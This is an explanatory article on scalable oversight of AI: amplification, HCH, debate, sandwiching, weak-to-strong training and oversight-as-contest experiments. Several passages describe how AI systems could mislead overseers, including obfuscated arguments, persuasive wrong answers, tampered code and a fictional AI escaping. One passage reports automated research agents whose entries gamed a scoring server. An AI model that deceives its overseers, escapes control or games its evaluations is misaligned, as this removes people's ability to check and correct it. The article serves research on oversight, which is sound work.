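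Designers also have to decide how long the imagined H should think. Very long reflection might change her priorities and make her care less about the real world. Christiano preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions. But an H who thinks for only a few hours may not be clever enough to judge an advanced system.

Arbital's *Act based agents*, which covers this and similar designs, says that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. Users can be somewhat slower, and could, for example, take a few days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds. They could also consult other agents of the same kind or delegate the judgement to people they trust.

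### Bootstrapping

Christiano proposed bootstrapping as a way to find a smart enough overseer. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than itself. The smarter agent can then help judge the next, and the process continues until technology rather than the overseer sets the limit.

In practice, H would consult A while rating A's proposals. If A proposed a route for a new railway, H might ask it how many houses the line would pass. A's answer is another action that H could rate, again with A's help, and so on without end. Nobody has to carry out the whole series, because the designers ask H to evaluate only some of the proposals, and A can learn from those to predict the other ratings. As A learns, it becomes a better assistant, which improves H's later evaluations.

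Bootstrapping requires H to recognise an improvement and to approve of handing over to a more capable overseer. One reader worried that a manipulator who persuaded H to hand over once would control every later decision.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Iterated amplification develops this idea into a training method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model *M*. In the simplest version, the designers repeatedly train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). To train a personal assistant, they would proceed as follows:

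1. H trains a first model, A₀, to do an assistant's work as H would do it. A₀ is no cleverer than H, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies.
2. H does the job again with copies of A₀ to help. One finds a time for the weekly meeting, another balances the client's budget, and H combines their answers. This is the amplification step.
3. The designers train a new model, A₁, to produce quickly and alone what H and the copies produced together. This is the distillation step.
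4. H works with copies of A₁, and the designers train A₂ on the results.

Suppose H wants to find the largest payment in 1,024 pages of accounts but has time to read only one page. A₁ learns to find the largest payment on a single page, as she does. H can then handle two pages by giving one to each of two copies of A₁ and reporting the larger of their answers. A₂ learns to do this alone, so H can handle four pages with two copies of A₂. The number of pages doubles with each step, so two copies of A₁₀ let her handle all 1,024, although she has never done more than read a page or compare two numbers.

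If H always works with two copies of the latest model, and imitation loses nothing, the number of people whose work each model reproduces follows a simple rule:

$$g_{n+1} = 2g_n + 1, \qquad g_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so } g_n = 2^n - 1$$

The tenth model does the work of 1,023 people, and the twentieth that of more than a million.

The model can't be trained directly on H's own solutions to hard problems, because H can't solve them alone and may be unable to tell whether someone else has. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposes iterated amplification, which builds up the training signal by combining solutions to easier problems. OpenAI notes that the process resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, a search uses the network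 to explore what might follow, and the network is then trained to predict the move that the search selects. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, iterated amplification has no external measure of success.

The method works only if H and her helpers still pursue what H cares about when they work together, and if distillation, the training that compresses their work into one model, introduces no new aims. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part. The method also assumes that a person with enough time and enough similar assistants could eventually solve any problem that a more intelligent system could.

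### A human consulting copies of the same arrangement

In Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* (2016), H has a machine that answers every question exactly as H would if she had the same machine. She can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The arrangement takes its name, HCH, from the title. It can be built up in stages:

$$\text{HCH}_0 = \text{H alone}, \qquad \text{HCH}_n = \text{H with access to HCH}_{n-1}$$

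These stages approach HCH as *n* grows. A reader pointed out that reaching HCH through training would take infinitely many rounds, so any real system can only approximate it.

Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. It is an alternative to the utility function that ambitious value learning looks for, and nobody has to infer H's values from her behaviour because she and her copies work out the answer themselves. Christiano did not know whether a system trained to approximate HCH would be as capable as the learning method behind it. If H is more guarded about what she accepts from her helpers, the result is more likely to reflect her interests but can do less.

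This approach depends on whether good reasoning can be divided into steps small enough for H. Finding the largest payment is easy to divide, but detecting fraud may not be. An invoice on page 12 may look suspicious only to someone who remembers the delivery note on page 900. H could ask her helpers to list every invoice and match the lists, but she would first have to suspect that kind of fraud.

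### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose recursive reward modelling, a version in which the helpers assist H in judging work. In reward modelling, a reward model learns from H's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to raise its score. H first trains an agent, A₁, in this way on a task simple enough to judge alone. She then uses A₁ to help her evaluate A₂, which does a harder task, and A₂ to help her evaluate A₃.

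Suppose A₂ writes fantasy novels. H would have to read each one to the end to score it, which is slow and expensive. Her helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and H can train helpers to do them by the same method. The list of jobs has to be complete, though. If nobody checks whether A₂ has copied its plot from another book, training may reward copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the proposal omits.

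They assume that, for many important tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. In support, they cite the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. For example, it can take impossibly long to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

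The assumption often fails for yes-or-no questions. Asked whether a drug causes birth defects, a system can answer "no" without doing any research, but H may need years of research to find out whether it was right. Leike and colleagues reply that H can ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation can mislead her, as Wen and colleagues found when their models learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Leike and colleagues also cite peer review as evidence that judging research is often much easier than doing it. However, two NeurIPS committees disagreed on a quarter of their decisions, which suggests that judging research is still quite hard.

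Some mathematical work is easier to oversee than other work. If an AI system writes a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, a computer program can check every step, even if the system is much smarter than its overseer. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. If the system writes the proof in ordinary prose, mathematicians have to read it, and they may miss a subtle gap. Even if a computer has checked the proof, they must still decide whether the result is interesting.

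A participant in a 2026 discussion of approval-directed agents wondered whether people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao chose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can judge mathematical work much more easily. The person he was replying to thought that some people just enjoy thinking about numbers. If judging is much harder outside mathematics, assistants trained on H's judgements will be least reliable on questions about what is good, where ambitious value learning also has the most difficulty.

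### Debate

H could also use a second AI system to criticize the first one's answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might work when an AI system submits a large change to a program. The reviewing agent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a library of shared code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company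 runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much debate could help a judge. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle only questions in NP. If both debaters play perfectly, debate lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about games are in PSPACE. A proof that the first player in a board game can force a win would have to give a winning response to every possible reply, and could be far too long for the judge to read. In a debate, one agent plays first, the other chooses the best replies it can, and the judge only has to watch a single game.

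Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into steps that neither side can check. Suppose it defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is flawed. Its opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it. If the opponent has to challenge one step at random, it misses the flawed step 99 times out of 100. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously when researchers tried out debates.

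In 2024, Brown-Cohen and other researchers avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. The coding agent would then have to document why every part of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge can look at just one small part of the argument.

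Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage by giving the two sides different roles. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The prover has to find an error in the estimates, and the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw.

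In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true, which is the right estimate for anyone who knows that one step is wrong but not which one. The prover can't say which estimate is mistaken, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also beat any dishonest estimator, but only if it can find a stable argument.

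An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance and treats the steps as independent, it gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. The prover can show that any particular step is certain, but that corrects an error of just one percentage point. An argument that a program works because at least seven of ten independent tests support it is more stable. Lowering the probability of each test from 95% to 94% lowers the probability of the conclusion only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

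The method therefore rejects some true claims that depend on long and delicate chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the steps rest on imprecise human judgements, and an honest prover needs only one stable argument. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error. The theorems also assume that people answer the final small questions correctly, so the wrong side wins if the judge misreads the version number.

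### When the helpers make the same mistakes

Extra helpers improve a judgement only if they don't all go wrong together. Suppose H asks three assistants a yes-or-no question and accepts the majority's answer. Each assistant is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or 89.6% of the time. If the three are identical and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and H might as well have asked one of them. Copies of a single model are much closer to this case.

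Errors also build up when a task has many parts. If a conclusion depends on ten answers, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, all ten are right only 11% of the time. Using the majority answer of three independent assistants for each part raises this to 33%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, each answer would have to be about 99% reliable, which would take a majority of thirteen independent assistants. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one agent's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next. They suggest using varied groups of agents and training some to look for the others' errors.

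In HCH, every helper is a copy of H. Consulting copies gives her more time and lets her divide up the work, so it should remove mistakes she makes because she is tired or in a hurry. But if it never occurs to her to ask whether fish feel pain, no copy will raise the question, and a million of them could plan a fishing industry without considering it. Her error would move to the lower levels of HCH but remain. When Christiano suggested that H's approval should guide A's internal reasoning as well as its actions, a reader similarly objected that this would only move H's errors one level down.

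Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), gives the example of a network that plays Go better the longer it runs. Another network can learn to reach the same moves faster. But if the original stops improving at some level, so will its successors, because they get no outside feedback on whether they are winning. Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. His reply is less convincing for beliefs people never question than for mistakes they tend to notice after more thought.

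### Do good parts make a good whole?

Yudkowsky also doubts that a large organisation of well-meaning helpers will be well-meaning as a whole. He compares such an organisation to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written instructions for manipulating symbols. If one of those replies is a restaurant order, the man's taste in food has no influence on it. If thousands of people each work for one day on a small piece of a problem, and nobody sees the whole, their good intentions may have just as little influence on the result.

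He asks how a group of people who can learn algebra in a day but then have to stop could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They might do this by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood, but then they could not tell whether it served good or bad ends.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system becomes dangerous when something inside it searches for ways to achieve the wrong end. He hoped to build weak agents that don't run such a search, combine them without starting one, and repeat the process. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether difficult thinking can be divided into parts that people understand. Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

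Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about imitation. A perfect copy of a good person would be good, and would have no hidden aims the original lacked. But he thought perfect imitation would require an AI system more powerful than the person. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So the designers would need a safe superintelligence before they could begin.

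The guarantee doesn't hold if the system imitates a human imperfectly. Yudkowsky imagines a system that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. People can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as secretly signalling mobile phones. Similarly, if designers know only that people can't tell the system from a human, the system may still do anything that people can't detect.

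Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He was relying on a smarter overseer with insight into A's reasoning, and on techniques to stop A from behaving badly in rare situations. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He also argued that even if amplification failed, the overseer at each stage would be nearly as smart as the system in training, because developers would already have built a system only slightly weaker. This reduces the capability gap at every stage, but it requires every earlier system to be trustworthy.

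*ALBA*, an essay about an earlier version of the scheme, questions whether "trustworthy" can keep its meaning as systems become more capable. A reward function may match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in every unusual one people can think of, but a more capable agent could bring about circumstances nobody has considered. Christiano accepted that his whole approach might break down here, though he thought being aligned at a given level of capability had at least a plausible meaning.

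### Flaws that training can find

Wei Dai objected that training can exploit flaws in H's judgement even if A never tries to deceive anyone. Leike and colleagues describe a related failure in Atari games, where researchers trained an agent against a reward model that had stopped learning. The reward model's scores rose while the agent's actual performance in the game collapsed. Continued human feedback can correct such flaws as they appear, if people notice them.

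Dai was much less worried about versions of amplification in which the model imitates H and her helpers, and evaluation is used only to check that its reasoning can be inspected. He thought Christiano intended to train the model by evaluating its answers as well, which would let training exploit many more kinds of flaw. He pointed out that even a simple training process could eventually find every flaw if it had enough computing power. In the early rounds, when both the model and its overseer are weak, even a moderately clever process might be smarter than either.

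The researcher who proposed searching earlier versions of the model for such flaws replied that people could use tools to look inside the model in the early rounds, when it is still simple. The search also relies on training being gradual, and Dai wasn't sure it always would be. A future training method might predict the result of a series of small changes and jump straight to it.

### Keeping approval without amplification

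In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended the idea of approval-directed agents but rejected iterated amplification. He doesn't think its algorithms would work very well, or that the resulting systems would be powerful enough to make much difference to the danger from superintelligence.

Byrnes considers approval useful because it can affect an agent's choice before the agent acts. An agent that wants a high rating tomorrow has a reason to deceive or brainwash H, but one that judges each plan by what H would think of it today will reject a plan to brainwash her, because she would be appalled by it. Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. For example, a man may want the good opinion of an honest friend he admires and be certain that he could win it with a lie. When he considers lying, he imagines what his friend would think of the idea and decides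 against it.

A machine would consider far more plans than H could inspect, so it would have to consult a learned imitation of her, which might differ from the real H in ways that matter. The imitation would also know no more than she does. If the machine wanted to explore a new effect in plasma physics that she had never heard of, her imagined opinion would be useless. Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem. In the discussion, a reader asked what would correct the machine if the approval it imagined differed from what was actually good. Byrnes replied that he was offering an account of how such motives work in people, and had no plan yet for building them into a machine.

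## How well do weaker overseers do in experiments?

Amplification and debate both assume that a weaker overseer can judge a stronger system if she has the right help. This is awkward to test because the overseer must be unable to judge the work alone, but somebody must know the right answer to check her judgment. Researchers therefore choose overseers who lack some of the knowledge, time or ability the task requires, and compare their verdicts with known answers.

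### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the outcome at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from a lot of outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training would have to find a way to get only sound advice from it, and doctors would then assess the result. Researchers could repeat the experiment until they had a method that worked the first time non-experts tried it on a new task. The method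 would need to work the first time because nobody could check the work of a system that surpassed every expert.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU contains exam questions, many requiring specialised knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could discuss each question with a chatbot that often made mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

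| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked the model about each possible answer in a separate conversation and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and checked them against the story.

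They were worse at judging when they were right. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were correct 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. An overseer who approved only the answers she felt certain about would still have approved many wrong ones.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. On QuALITY, they were weak largely because of the time limit, since most educated readers can answer its questions if they read the whole story. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five members of each group because that person beat the model without help. This kept the overseers weaker than the system, but made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. The chatbot was unreliable, but its developers had trained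 it to be helpful, and it had no incentive to mislead participants.

### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it, with no opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that this resembles the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept what one model has told her. Researchers can assign the model a wrong answer to find out how judges cope when it argues for one.

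Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared consultancy with debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four language models stood in for human judges. Every question had two possible answers, and consultants argued for the wrong one half the time. In three of the tasks, the answer depended on an article that the judge could not see, but debaters could quote from it and a tool verified their quotations. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any weakness was in ability alone.

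On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a consultant who is wrong half the time gives a judge little to rely on. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone. The table shows the results for the text-only tasks.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article withheld | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing withheld |
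|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (as strong as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters could supply, though every judge did even better when it could read the article itself. When the gap was in ability rather than information, debate helped one judge and made no clear difference to another. These two judges are the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to use debate to supervise systems that reason better than people do.

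Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how developers would use these methods in training. On text-only tasks where nothing was withheld from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. Consultancy judges were about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

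Some made-up numbers show why this trade may be worth making. Suppose a judge in a consultancy accepts everything, so that she is right 84% of the time. Suppose that in a debate she accepts 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. She is then right

$$0.84 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.55 = 0.844$$

or 84.4% of the time, which is hardly any better. But training on her verdicts would reward every one of the model's mistakes in the consultancy, and fewer than half of them in the debate.

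Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, and extra rounds of argument made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues did not train any model to win debates. The companies that made the debaters had already trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. The researchers say they do not know whether people will be able to follow and judge the arguments of superhuman systems.

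Studies with human judges have had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in early experiments where people debated questions about short stories. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises later work with human and AI judges, who were again more accurate under debate than under consultancy in which the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, so the problem was more a lack of information than a lack of intelligence.

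### Weak-to-strong generalisation

All these methods try to improve the overseer's judgement. Another possibility is that a strong system could learn the right lesson from poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model as the supervisor and a large one as the student:

1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
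2. They trained the large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, and called the result the strong ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. PGR doesn't show whether the student is good enough to rely on, and the student in this example still gets 28% of its answers wrong.

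Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, though how much better depended on the task. A student can do this if it already knows how to do the task and only has to learn which task its supervisor has in mind. For example, if someone sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets a quarter of them wrong, it is still fairly clear what she is trying to do, and a better reader can then sort them more accurately than she did.

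| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 standard language tests | Often over half for the largest students, but about a quarter with the smallest supervisor | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the last figure to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% when the models were close in size, near zero with the smallest supervisors | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
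| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task had the worst results, and it is the most relevant to direct supervision because developers use such predictions to score a model's behaviour. The chess results give some support to Christiano's idea of bootstrapping, but the same technique helped only a little on the language tests and not at all with chatbot preferences.

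Burns and colleagues accept that Christiano's point about perfect imitation applies to their students. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match its supervisor's labels would match the errors too, and its PGR would be zero. Students did better partly because their training stopped before they had learned to imitate the supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. The reward for confidence counteracted this by letting the student disagree with labels when it was confident they were wrong. This amounts to a simple mistake model, which assumes that the supervisor is wrong when a confident student disagrees with it.

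Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future systems. Their students had never learned to predict small language models, whereas future systems will have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Those systems may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and could easily reproduce her judgement, including its errors. The students had also been trained on many human discussions of the kinds of question they were asked, so their supervisors only had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down, which may be easier than drawing out superhuman knowledge. The experiments also did not test systems with aims of their own, which could have something to gain by misleading their supervisors.

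A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derived upper and lower bounds on a student's errors. It found that the main limits are the supervisor and the student's training objective. The supervisor has to do well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The student must not train for so long that it learns the supervisor's errors.

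### AI agents work on the problem

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is similar to the task where OpenAI's student models had done worst.

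Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then spent five more days, or 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. It also reached 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a programming task, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

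*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the agents' methods, including one with a PGR of 0.78 that explicitly models the supervisor's mistakes. This method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong from clues such as the supervisor's confidence, which answer the strong model preferred before training, and whether it kept that preference when the question was reworded. It combines these estimates with the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model.

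The method can learn about the supervisor's mistakes without any correct labels only because it assumes that the strong model's preferences are a fairly good guide to the truth. This assumption seems to have failed when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Accuracy improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that letting the model reason before it chose could have drawn out stronger preferences.

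The agents also had help that nobody will have when supervising a superhuman system. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned their PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were therefore using the test questions to search for a good method, so the score of 0.97 is probably too high. The results on mathematics and programming are better evidence, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for those tasks. In sandwiching, by contrast, the goal is a method that people can trust before anyone has checked its results.

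Some of the agents' entries scored well without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results. This inspection is manageable for now. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports the view that judging work is easier than doing it. They expect inspection to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but that nobody understands. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to improve their scores on public benchmarks for alignment failures, so the agents again had a measurable target.

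### Oversight as a contest

The students in these experiments were not trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and an adversary. They use Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If these are $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for its opponent, the overseer wins with probability

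$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins one contest in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then asked how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, which they measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected greater ability to make no difference until a model understood the game, then to raise its rating steadily until the model played perfectly, after which it would stop helping. For example, a toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. They found this pattern in a simple counting game and then studied four games that resemble oversight.

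| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | Judges improve, debaters stay the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that someone has tampered with a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
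| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseers improve, adversaries barely change | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful of the four games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer who acted at random in the other three would almost never win. The estimates therefore give little reason for confidence in any of the games, and the estimated success rates fall as the gap in capability between overseer and system grows.

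The 400-point gap is in general ability, and the estimates allow the overseer to cross it in several steps by bootstrapping. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. Suppose an overseer is rated 400 points above an equally capable adversary, and both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. If the overseer crosses the gap in one step, the two are evenly matched and it wins 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 76% chance of winning each and a 58% chance of winning both. With four steps of 100 points, its chance of winning all of them falls to 52%.

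Without that initial advantage, dividing the gap lowers the overseer's chance of success from 9% in one step to 6% in two. Bootstrapping therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the adversary.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process with each new system. If every round has an independent 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding that outcome falls to about half after 69 rounds.

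Nobody ran the several-step version. Engels and colleagues calculated its success from ratings in single contests, assuming that the trends would continue and that the steps would not affect one another. The adversaries were ordinary models told to play a part, and a model trained to win might do much better. In the programming game, more capable models were more likely to produce a program that met the rules, but the overseers caught their working attempts just as often as those of less capable models. Their higher ratings therefore reflected greater programming skill, so the game doesn't show that more capable models are better at deceiving an overseer.

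### When the overseer and the system make the same mistakes

In many of these experiments, one AI system judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when the two tend to be wrong about the same things. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract this agreement:

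$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they are both right or both wrong on 82%. If the actual figure is 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this established measure to account for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they give each option.

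Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. More accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but the bias remained after controlling for accuracy. It was generally weaker in the larger judges. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because models from different families can also make similar mistakes.

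Differences between models also helped in weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks, and students gained more when their errors were less like their supervisors'. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5%, and models trained on correct labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. But 86.3% was not a true ceiling, because on questions where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The student had apparently learned something from its weaker supervisor that training on correct labels did not teach. A weaker overseer can therefore contribute knowledge, as long as her errors differ from the system's.

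This may become harder to arrange with AI overseers. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The questions were all multiple choice, so the pattern may differ for essays or computer programs. Goel and colleagues also could not show that similarity itself causes judges' favouritism or limits what students learn. To test that, they would have to make a model's errors less like another's without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do this.
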